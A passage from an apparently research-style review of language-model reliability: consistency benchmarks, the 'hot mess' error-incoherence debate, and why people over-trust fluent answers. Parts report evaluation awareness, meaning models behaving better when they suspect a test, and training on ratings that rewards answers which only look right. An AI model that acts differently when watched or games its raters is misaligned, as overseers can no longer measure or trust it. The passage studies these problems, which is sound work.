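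In that study's medical cases, models that applied concepts more consistently tended to repeat more of the errors that doctors had identified, so consistency was not a sign of safety there either.

A better way to test a commitment is to create a situation in which the model has to keep it. For example, to see whether a model will keep a confidence, a tester can give it private information and then have someone else ask for it. The tester can repeat this in several new conversations, using different kinds of pressure.

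### When a change of role is appropriate

Some changes in character are what the user wants. A novelist may want dialogue for a villain, and a company may want its customer service agent to be formal. Language models can play many parts because they first learn from text by and about many kinds of people. Lu and colleagues share the view that the usual assistant is one of these characters, and that later training makes it the default.

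A model's answers shouldn't change when someone reorders a questionnaire, but they can reasonably change when a user asks it to play a villain. Its commitments should usually stay the same in both cases. For example, a model can write a convincing threat for a novel and still refuse to help the user threaten a neighbour.

The capping experiment suggests that a model's manner can, to some extent, change without its commitments changing. With capping, Qwen still played the broker of inside information, but it offered ethical alternatives or refused the harmful requests. A benchmark that counted every change of voice as drift would not have separated the two.

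### Behaviour during tests

Ordinary use is the hardest setting to test, because some models behave differently when they detect a test. They may recognize one from an artificial scenario or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. A model can have it without any human-like feeling of being watched, since it only has to detect differences between tests and ordinary use and respond to them.

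For its system card on Claude Opus 4.6, a report on its tests of the model, Anthropic (2026) weakened the patterns inside the model that represent awareness of being tested. The system card, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, especially cooperation with harmful system prompts and misuse, while results on other evaluations changed little.

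Anthropic gives two possible interpretations. The model may be more willing to take part in harmful misuse in real settings than the tests suggest. Or suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the same suspicion would also protect against real misuse. The experiment can't settle which is right because it doesn't show how often the suspicion arises in ordinary use.

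An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 2% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 80% of test cases but only 5% of real ones, the rates are:

- in tests: 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.48%;
- in use: 0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 2% = about 1.9%.

Misbehaviour would be about four times as common in use (1.9%) as in the tests (0.48%). Repeating the tests would make the test estimate more precise, but wouldn't bring it closer to the rate in use. If the model suspected a test equally often in both settings, this difference would disappear.

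It is also hard to measure how often a model suspects a test. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 mentioned that it might be in a test more often than other recent Claude models did. Data from Petri, another measure, suggested the opposite, but Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong. Counting such remarks can also miss cases where a model responds to signs of a test without mentioning them.

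OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it. The company wrote that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. It said readers should weigh that lack against the failures that remain, the findings on evaluation awareness, and the limits of monitoring.

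## Do more capable models behave more consistently?

More capable models solve more tasks, but those released up to May 2026 weren't reliably more consistent from one run to the next. Researchers disagree about whether further gains in capability will fix this. Some think they should, without special effort, because a system that can always do a task will get the same result every time. Others see consistency as a separate property that developers have to measure and work on directly. A company whose agent sometimes gets refunds wrong needs to know which view is right to decide whether to wait for the next model or pay for extra checks now.

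### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues, a team at Princeton, treat reliability as separate from capability. They looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other industries with dangerous failures judge their systems, and found four recurring concerns:

- consistency: repeated runs give the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost;
- robustness: performance holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request;
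- predictability: the agent's stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail;
- safety: the agent keeps to its rules, and its failures do little harm.

They split these into 12 measures and tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test that requires searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. They also handled 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the ones left after an audit found errors in the other 24.

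Each agent did every task five times, with the temperature set to zero where users can set it. In separate rounds, the researchers changed the conditions. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each instruction, with typos, abbreviations and asides. Software injected faults, such as timeouts, into 20% of tool calls, and also renamed data fields and changed date formats. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the run for broken rules.

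The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It rose only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy climbed steadily. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, perhaps because τ-bench's tasks are more structured. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, since an average would hide a rare catastrophe. The individual measures moved very differently:

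| Measure | Newer models compared with older ones |
| --- | --- |
| Same outcome on repeated runs | Still low, with no dependable rise on both tests |
| Same steps on repeated runs | Similar types of action, but in a varying order |
| Same cost on repeated runs | Still varies widely, especially on GAIA |
| Success with reworded requests | Modest gains and large differences between models |
| Success despite tool faults or new data formats | Close to the maximum for most models |
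| Calibration | Clearly better |
| Discrimination (higher confidence in successes than in failures) | Better on τ-bench, flat or worse on GAIA |
| Keeping to the rules | Fewer violations, but wrong charges and refunds remain the most common kind |

Some of these results depend on how hard each test was. In the published outline of the fault-injection code, the software itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30% chance of success on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. Only about one fault in ten would survive all three retries, so the agent would see an error in about 2% of its calls. Such a mild test may explain why most models did so well.

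Some paraphrases may also have been easier than the originals, which could hide part of a model's sensitivity to wording. In one published example, the original question asks about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The paraphrase names Paris, which removes two steps of reasoning.

A model's calibration can improve without any improvement in discrimination, which is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If a model always states 90% confidence, its calibration error disappears when its success rate rises from 60% to 90%, but its confidence still doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. Rabanser and colleagues think developers may have trained for better calibration, but they can't confirm this because the companies don't disclose their training methods.

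### How accuracy limits the consistency score

The score for outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 0 if half its runs succeed, 0.36 if 80% succeed, and 1 if all succeed or all fail. An agent that fails every run of every task therefore gets a perfect score.

The June 2026 version of the paper corrects a mistake in this calculation that four readers had found in an earlier preprint, so consistency figures from that preprint are out of date. The corrected score still slightly overstates the consistency of unsteady agents. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but it would average 0.2 because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure.

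Accuracy also sets a lower limit on the score. Over many runs, an agent with an average success rate of a can't score below (2a − 1)², which is its score when every task has the same chance of success. The upper limit is essentially 1 at any success rate, because the agent could get the same result every time it repeats a given task.

| Average success rate | Lowest possible consistency score |
| --- | --- |
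| 5% | 0.81 |
| 20% | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.96 |

Rabanser and colleagues describe all four dimensions as independent of raw capability. This is true of consistency for an agent that succeeds half the time, because it can have any consistency score. But an agent that succeeds 99% of the time can't be very inconsistent, so a model that becomes good enough at a fixed set of tasks must also become consistent on them. According to an appendix, the score is scaled by the largest variance possible at the agent's own accuracy, which would remove this link, but the paper's formula scales it by a constant.

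In another appendix, Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. They agree that this is true in the limit but call it "practically vacuous", because leading models are far from perfect on realistic tests and researchers keep designing harder tests as the models improve. Unless they are nearly perfect, two agents with the same accuracy can differ in consistency, as Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder Full did on the everyday errands in ShellBench.

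The reply is convincing for tests that researchers keep making harder. It is weaker for someone who gives an agent the same chores every week, because those chores don't get harder when a new model comes out. A better model could solve this person's problem, but its success rate would have to be very close to 100%. An agent with a 95% chance of success on each run would complete five daily runs in a row only 77% of the time.

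### Are smaller models steadier?

Smaller models in the Princeton study were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so they vary more between runs. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, a web page that accompanies the study, presents this explanation as fact and concludes that larger models alone won't solve the reliability problem. But the study didn't test the explanation, and there are at least two simpler ones.

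The small models may be consistent partly because they fail often. An agent that succeeds on 5% of runs must score at least 0.81 for consistency, while one that succeeds on half could get any score. A model can therefore become less consistent as it improves, because it starts to sometimes pass tasks it used to always fail.

The GAIA results by difficulty level may show the same effect. As tasks got harder, consistency usually rose or fell steadily, depending on the model, rather than being lowest at medium difficulty as one might expect. Consistency should fall when a strong model's success rate drops from near 100% towards 50%, and rise when a weak model's drops from 50% towards 0%.

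The temperature may also have favoured the small models. Six of the 15 models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their providers don't let users set the temperature, so they ran at the default, while all five small models ran at zero. Some of the larger models' variation may therefore come from sampling. Sampling can't explain everything, because reasoning models were still generally more reliable than comparable models without reasoning.

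Small differences between models on τ-bench also mean little. With five runs per task, a task can score only 1, 0.36 or 0.04. If half the tasks score 1 and the rest are split evenly between 0.36 and 0.04, the average over 26 tasks has a standard error of about 0.08.

### When the tasks become easy

Results on an easier test better fit the view that instability comes from limited ability. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which involved the whole Princeton team, applied several of the same measures to CORE-Bench v1.1. Each of the benchmark's 39 tasks requires an agent to run the code behind a published scientific paper and answer questions about the results. Five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, did every task five times in the same harness.

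On average, 93% of runs succeeded, and more accurate models were also more consistent. The most accurate model had the steadiest outcomes and token use. Part of this link is automatic, since a 93% success rate alone guarantees a consistency score of at least 0.74. Five models from one company are also a small sample. Still, the result shows that much of the instability goes away once a set of tasks is easy for the models.

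The agents' confidence ratings did not improve in the same way. They rated their confidence at 32.1% on average, although 93% of their runs succeeded. None clearly did better than random guessing at telling its successes from its failures. Their ratings depended on the number of command-line error messages they had seen, which was unrelated to whether they succeeded. The better calibration in the Princeton study therefore doesn't carry over to every task and harness.

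Mehta also found that the most accurate of four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was the most consistent in its steps. Across the models, accuracy was 82% to 87% on tasks where ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and 41% to 65% on tasks where they followed four or more. Hard tasks explain part of this gap because they cause both errors and variation.

On the hard tasks, agents that behaved consistently were more often wrong than right. They behaved consistently in 61 cases (each case is one model on one hard task), and the scoring program marked 52 of them wrong. Mehta estimates that about 30% of those 52 were correct answers worded differently, which still leaves about 36 wrong, or 60% of the consistent cases.

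### Do the remaining errors become more random?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked only at a model's errors and asked how much they vary from run to run. They split error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around the typical one. *Error-incoherence* is the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 as the mistakes become entirely inconsistent.

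For a single check that a model passes with probability p, the average squared error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is therefore p. System A, which always fails the same 20 tasks out of 100, has an error-incoherence of 0. System B, which has an 80% chance of passing each task, has an error-incoherence of 0.8, although both systems make the same number of errors on average. Hägele and colleagues used this kind of calculation for software tests and a related one, based on probabilities, for multiple-choice questions.

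The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of downloadable models. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions, software bugs, and questions about AI safety. The models usually attempted each task at least 30 times. In every setting, their errors were less consistent on tasks where they reasoned longer or took more actions.

Harder questions also take more reasoning, so the researchers compared different answers to the same question. Answers with more reasoning than usual had a larger share of variance but were about as accurate as the others.

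*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a LessWrong post, points out that this comparison doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency. For many questions, short plausible arguments may support only one or two of the answer choices, while longer arguments can support several, so the effect could come from the questions instead of the models. Instructing a model to reason for longer is a better test of cause, and doing so slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

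In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As size increased, the share of error due to variance fell on easy general-knowledge questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it consistently.

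A rising share of variance does not mean that a model has become less consistent overall. Here is an invented example with two models and 100 tasks:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks it always passes | 40 | 88 |
| Tasks it passes half the time | 20 | 10 |
| Tasks it always fails | 40 | 2 |
| Error rate | 50% | 7% |
| Share of error due to variance | 10% | 36% |
| Princeton consistency score | 0.80 | 0.90 |

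The larger model makes far fewer errors and is unpredictable on half as many tasks, yet its error-incoherence is more than three times as high. There are almost no tasks it always fails, so the unpredictable tasks account for a larger share of its remaining errors. The larger model is clearly better for users, but its remaining failures are harder to anticipate.

### The dispute over the "hot mess"

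RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected to the word "incoherence" because, by this definition, a model that hardly ever errs can count as highly incoherent, while a broken one that always gives the same output counts as perfectly coherent. In the comments, one of the researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion. The paper now uses "error-incoherence" to make clear that the term describes only the makeup of the errors.

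RobertM also argued that in most of the paper's experiments, larger models became more coherent or stayed the same. In Google's Gemma 3 family, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. Another of the researchers replied that incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of the paper's three settings. One was the artificial task, and the other was a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals and organisations by intelligence and coherence. A survey of opinions is weak evidence of how language models behave, so the evidence from actual language models remains mixed. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship with intelligence inconsistent and describe the effect of longer tasks as their most robust finding.

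One commenter called even that finding trivial, since harder tasks produce more mistakes. But mistakes aren't always random, as Claude's consistent error on the cheese sandwich showed. On a pass-or-fail check, the share of error due to variance equals the success rate, so making the check harder would by itself lower that share. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain why the share rises with longer tasks.

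The largest disagreement is about what the results imply for future AI. Hägele and colleagues concluded that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of an unintended goal. RobertM thinks the experiments can't support conclusions about AI far beyond human ability, and one of the researchers conceded that some of the writing had overstated the conclusion. The models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the tasks had known right answers, so the results are weak evidence about much more capable systems with open-ended goals.

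Random-looking failures can also have different causes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, separates agents that lose track of earlier information, agents that never look for it, and agents that have it but still choose badly. It proposes repeating the key information just before a decision, or giving the agent a way to ask for more, to see which failures disappear. These tests are sensible, but the post reports no results.

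Averaging several answers is a more immediate remedy. With o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. If bias and variance each make up half the error, averaging four answers cuts the total error by 37.5% and variance's share of it from 50% to 20%. An agent can't use this method after taking an action it can't undo, such as sending a payment.

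Less variation isn't always better. Rabanser and colleagues note that a brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time, and a commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that the best strategy in some games is deliberately random.

### What the newest models add

The newest model in the Princeton study dates from May 2026, so the study can't show whether consistency has improved since then. Other tests suggest it may have. In ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra had mixed results less often than the average agent, and in Humanity's First Exam, the best models were far more consistent than the weakest.

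Both comparisons are between strong and weaker models, mostly from about the same time, and neither separates consistency from accuracy. METR's estimates cover models from different dates. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, the length of tasks that the model completes 50% of the time grew about twelvefold, while the length for 80% success grew about fivefold. The comparison is rough, because METR changed its tasks in between and a few failures on short tasks can lower the 80% figure a lot. Even so, it suggests that reliability is improving quickly, but more slowly than capability.

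The evidence fits a mixture of the two views. As models become more capable, they lose much of their instability on tasks that become easy for them, but they become unpredictable on hard tasks that they used to fail every time. A user who gives an agent harder work after each upgrade may therefore see little improvement in its consistency. A fairer test of whether consistency improves on its own would compare old and new models, with the same sampling settings, on sets of tasks where their average success rates are equal.

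## Why do people take fluent output as a sign of competence?

People take fluent output as a sign of competence partly because people who write well often know their subject. Judging knowledge by writing quality works reasonably well with people, but it misleads users of a language model, which can write equally well whether its answer is right or wrong. The best direct evidence is an experiment in which longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. There is less evidence about other features of good writing. People also sometimes trust AI too little.

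### Ease of reading and judgements of truth

Psychologists use the term *processing fluency* for how easy something feels to take in. It describes the reader's experience, while fluency as defined earlier describes the text, but well-formed sentences are usually easier to read. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, trace the research back to a 1977 experiment by Hasher and colleagues. Participants rated the truth of forty statements, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals". In a later session they rated another set of forty, half of them repeated from the first, and they rated the repeated statements as truer. The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth.

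If statements seem truer when they are easier to process, making them easier to read should make people more likely to believe them. Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested this in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* by changing only the colour of the letters. They showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. Students judged the harder statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones significantly more often.

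The effect of colour was small. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, put it at d = 0.13, meaning that the average judgements of clear and faint statements differed by 13% of a standard deviation. If the judgements followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen clear statement would seem truer than a randomly chosen faint one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if colour made no difference. A review of 70 studies found a larger effect for repetition, d = 0.49, which corresponds to about 64%.

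Later results for colour vary widely. Silva and colleagues list studies with effect sizes from 0.12 to 1.65. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) found no effect in two online experiments, even though participants read the high-contrast statements faster. When Aktepe and Heck combined these results with earlier ones, the effect looked less robust than researchers had thought.

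The famous colour experiment is therefore weak support for claims about chatbots. Repetition has a much more dependable effect, but a chatbot's answer is usually new to the reader. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment closer to writing style, in which people judged rhyming sayings, such as "Birds of a feather flock together", truer than versions that didn't rhyme, such as "Birds of a feather flock conjointly".

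### When is fluency a good cue?

Reber and Unkelbach argue that ease of processing is a reliable cue to truth as long as most of the statements a person has seen or heard are true. A statement often feels easy to process because the person has come across it before, and in that case it is probably true.

Similar reasoning applies to good writing. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an answer is right change as follows when a reader sees that it is fluent:

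odds after = odds before × P(fluent | right) / P(fluent | wrong)

Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of people's right answers are fluent but only 40% of their wrong ones are, perhaps because people who don't know the answer hesitate or get the terms wrong. Fluency is then twice as common among right answers as among wrong ones, so an answer that had an even chance of being right is 67% likely to be right if it is fluent. If a language model writes fluently in 99% of cases whether it is right or wrong, its fluency is no evidence either way, and the chance stays at 50%. A reader who treats the model like a person would still raise their estimate to 67%, because they wrongly assume that fluency is as informative in the model as it is in people.

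Even for ordinary statements, ease of reading may be least reliable as a sign of truth when readers don't already know whether a statement is true. *Truth feels easy*, which reports five experiments with 712 participants, found that people rated statements they knew to be true as easier to read than statements they knew to be false. In a large replication, this difference disappeared for statements whose truth participants didn't know, so ease of reading followed what they already believed.

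People can learn to interpret fluency differently. Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011), in *Fluency and positivity as possible causes of the truth effect*, showed students a set of statements and later asked them to judge those statements along with new ones. Without further information, the students judged 72% to 75% of the repeated neutral statements true, compared with 38% to 39% of the new ones. When the researchers told another group that everything in the first set had been false, that group judged 15% to 19% of the repeated statements true, compared with 55% to 61% of the new ones. The researchers compare the feeling of truth to the sense of depth created by converging lines on paper, which remains even when people know it is an illusion and decide not to act on it.

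Chatbot users have a harder task than those students, who could follow a simple new rule that familiar statements were false. No similar rule works for a chatbot's fluent answers, since most of them may well be right. Users have to ignore the fluency and find other evidence.

Other evidence can sometimes outweigh ease of processing. In the first experiment of *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, participants judged truth only by whether a statement came from an expert, a layperson or an unknown source. Adding pictures, which presumably made the statements easier to process, had no effect. Earlier research had found that repetition and advice about a statement's truth both affected people's judgments, so a credible source doesn't always override ease of processing.

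### From one answer to the next

A user who has seen one good answer still has to guess what else the model can do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) describe how people make such guesses with a *human generalisation function*, which gives a person's belief that a model will get one question right after they have seen its answer to another.

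These guesses matter because they determine which questions people give to the model. Its success rate in use is

Σ h(x | f) · t(x)

where h(x | f) is the share of question x among everything people ask model f, and t(x) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A more capable model can do worse by this measure. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. People who understand the limits of the arithmetic model will give it only arithmetic, so it will always be right. If people assume the other model can do all mathematics and ask it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it will be right only two thirds of the time.

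Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey to find out how people make these guesses. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics and logical puzzles.

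In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most pairs didn't change people's estimates at all. For example, a correct answer about a television comedy should barely raise confidence in a model's arithmetic. This counts against the idea that one impressive answer makes people trust a model with everything. The researchers then focused on pairs likely to change people's minds, so the full set of judgements overstates how often people generalise.

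When people do generalise, they seem to expect a model's abilities to be related in the same way as a person's. Someone who can solve university physics problems can almost certainly do school arithmetic. Llama 2 70B, one of the models in the study, answered an economics question correctly but failed a basic sum. It also worked out where players ended up after swapping positions in a football match, then got an almost identical question wrong. In both cases, participants who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

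Vafa and colleagues also concluded that larger models can do worse when people use them and mistakes are costly, but the evidence for this is weak. They trained a small language model to predict people's beliefs about which questions a model would answer correctly, then scored eight models on how well their answers matched those beliefs. GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, when right and wrong answers counted equally. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much as right ones, it had the worst score, 0.379, but the best was only 0.392, and the researchers estimated the scores from 500 sampled pairs of questions.

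At the 99-to-1 setting, the scoring also gives a model almost no credit for making fewer mistakes, because the score depends almost entirely on how doubtful people are about the questions the model gets wrong. If one model gets 20 questions in 100 wrong and another gets 60 wrong, and people are equally doubtful about all of them, the two models have almost the same score, even though the second gives its users three times as many chances to be misled. So the study shows that people were about as badly prepared for GPT-4's errors as for those of smaller models, but not that a cautious user would be worse off with GPT-4.

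In the same year, Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models still made errors on easy tasks, and that human checkers missed some of the models' errors. Errors on easy tasks are now much rarer in the best models, which answered nearly all the elementary prompts in Humanity's First Exam correctly. But this makes a user less likely to see one in a short trial and learn that a model that handles hard questions can fail an easy one.

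### People's confidence and the model's own

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with how often the model was right and with the model's own confidence. For multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence was the probability it gave to its chosen letter. For trivia questions, it was the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true.

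The model then explained its answer. Participants read the question and the explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right, without seeing the model's own figure. In the first experiment, 122 people judged 40 questions each. The questions were hard enough that most participants had to rely on the explanation.

The researchers looked at two differences between people's confidence and the model's. The *calibration gap* concerns whether confidence matches accuracy. They sorted the answers into groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

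ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |confidence_m − accuracy_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. If people's confidence in a group of answers averages 90% and 60% of the answers are right, that group has an error of 0.30. People's calibration error was much larger than the model's for all three models tested. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people were too confident. For GPT-3.5, their error was about 0.29, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than others.

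The *discrimination gap* concerns whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | People's confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
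| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to people.

People's overconfidence may not be as large in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Participants who expected the models to be as accurate as they are on more typical questions would have looked overconfident for that reason alone. The models are also old, and if people are equally confident in a newer model that is right more often, they will be less overconfident on average. This objection applies less to the discrimination gap, because people could have rated right answers higher than wrong ones whatever the overall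 accuracy.

Following the model's advice does not by itself show over-trust. On the multiple-choice questions, participants' own answers matched the model's 82% of the time. When the answers differed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. The participants, who knew little about the subjects, were therefore better off accepting the model's answers, even though they overestimated how often those answers were right.

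### Length and confident wording

In a second experiment with 179 other participants, Steyvers and colleagues changed the explanations. The model's output described it as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer, and included a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The researchers varied the stated confidence and length regardless of whether the answer was right.

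People's confidence rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure". It was also higher after short explanations than after none, and highest after long ones. The Bayes factor for the difference between long and short explanations was 25, which means the data were 25 times as likely if length mattered as if it didn't.

The longer explanations didn't improve people's judgement. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the researchers' test gave evidence of no effect. Long explanations contain more reasons as well as more words, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people responded to the reasons or the length. Either way, the explanations made people more confident without helping them judge the answers, because the model could produce plausible reasons for wrong answers too.

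Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's own confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as when a "not sure" explanation went with an answer the model was unsure about. Both gaps narrowed for all three models. This was a reanalysis, so no participant used a system that always matched its wording to its confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, people's own answers didn't become more accurate, because they could better recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know the right one. A "not sure" warning would therefore help most when the user can look the answer up or ask someone else.

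The researchers offer two possible reasons why models sound surer than their probabilities warrant. People tend to prefer detailed explanations, and training on their preferences may have taught models to write convincingly. The other possible reason is that once a model has written down an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it, as with the "deli meat" in the cheese sandwich.

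### Which features of an answer make people trust it?

Only an experiment that changes one feature and keeps the rest the same can show that the feature itself raises trust. The evidence is much better for some features than for others:

| Feature | Evidence that it affects confidence or judged truth |
| --- | --- |
| Confident wording | Strong effect in an experiment with language models' answers |
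| Longer explanation | Clear effect in the same experiment, though longer explanations also contain more reasons |
| Repetition | Well-established effect in experiments with short statements |
| Rhyme | Effect in an experiment with sayings |
| Clear lettering | Conflicting experiments with short statements |
| Positive content | Weak correlation, but no clear effect when researchers varied it |

None of these experiments varied a chatbot's grammar, warmth or human-like manner. The experiment on positive content came closest to testing warmth. Unkelbach and colleagues wrote cheerful and gloomy versions of 60 false statements, such as one about climbers succeeding or dying on a mountain. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average truth rating was 54 for the cheerful versions and 53 for the gloomy ones. Participants tended to give slightly higher truth ratings to statements that made them feel better,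 with a correlation of 0.07. A chatbot's friendliness toward its user may have a quite different effect from cheerful content in a statement.

Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment in which people identified strings of letters faster when the strings followed a pattern they had already learned. This suggests that a familiar grammatical structure makes text easier to process, but Reber and Unkelbach note a lack of research on whether structural similarity also makes a statement seem truer.

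Recent studies show that people have trouble judging AI-written text, but they don't show that fluency is the cause. In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), 81 participants rated fluent false passages 6.28 on average and true ones 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .43). The paper calls this a "fluency trap". But participants might have failed to spot the false passages in clumsy prose too, because they didn't know the facts. To test whether fluency matters, researchers would have to compare polished and clumsy versions of the same false claims.

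In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers couldn't reliably tell whether a research abstract was written by a person, a language model or a person with a model's help. They relied on cues such as clarity, completeness and the conventions of academic writing, which were unreliable signs of authorship.

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had people evaluate answers from several models over three rounds of increasingly demanding tasks. The evaluators relied increasingly on surface features, so some well-written wrong answers passed as credible. However, the scoring forms changed along with the tasks, so the study can't show whether the tasks, the forms or perhaps fatigue caused the shift.

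### When people trust AI too little

People can also reject an AI system that would have helped them. Researchers call this *algorithm aversion*, particularly when people give up on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. In the survey by Vafa and colleagues, people also reacted more to mistakes than to correct answers. Their predictive model gave a 46% chance that a person would change their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. Mistakes on easy questions were especially damaging. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour did little to change expectations for a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer changed them much more.

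Telling people that a text comes from AI can lower their opinion of it. *Beyond "Made with AI"* cites experiments by Altay and Gilardi (2024) in which people rated news headlines with an AI label as less accurate, even if the headlines were true or written by a person.

People can think less of AI writing in general and still believe a particular piece of it. In *LLM or Human?*, readers who knew who had written each abstract gave lower quality ratings to those written entirely by a language model. They preferred abstracts that a model had edited, which 55% selected, compared with 27% to 28% for each of the other kinds. But their stated trust was neutral while they were guessing the authorship and positive once they knew it, even for abstracts written entirely by a model.

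Much of the apparent conflict between over-trust and algorithm aversion could come down to whether people have noticed a mistake. One good exchange gives them no error to react to, and a fluent wrong answer may look like a good exchange. If a system is wrong at a rate of e and its user notices a share d of the errors, the chance of noticing at least one error in n independent answers is

1 − (1 − e·d)^n

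If a system is wrong 20% of the time, a user who recognises every error has a 67% chance of noticing at least one error in five answers. A user who recognises only a quarter of the errors has a 23% chance in five answers and a 5% chance in a single answer.

Now suppose that users who have noticed no errors expect the system to be right 90% of the time, and users who have noticed at least one expect 50%. If everyone recognises a quarter of the errors, then after five answers 77% of users will have noticed none and will expect too much, while the other 23% will expect too little. Their average expectation is about 81%, close to the true rate of 80%. A survey that reported only the average would show no over-trust, although every user in this example is wrong about how often the system is right.

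## Are trained evaluators misled too, and does training on their ratings make it worse?

Paid and trained evaluators also miss many errors, especially in confident answers, and training a model on their approval can reward answers that only look right. OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o in April 2025 shows something like this can happen in a real product. The best-known laboratory demonstration is weaker evidence than its results suggest, because the model often lacked the text needed to answer correctly.

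### How ratings shape a model

Developers usually turn ratings into behaviour by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. People can't rate every answer a model produces in training, so developers fit a second model, the *reward model*, which predicts the raters' choices by giving each answer a score r:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

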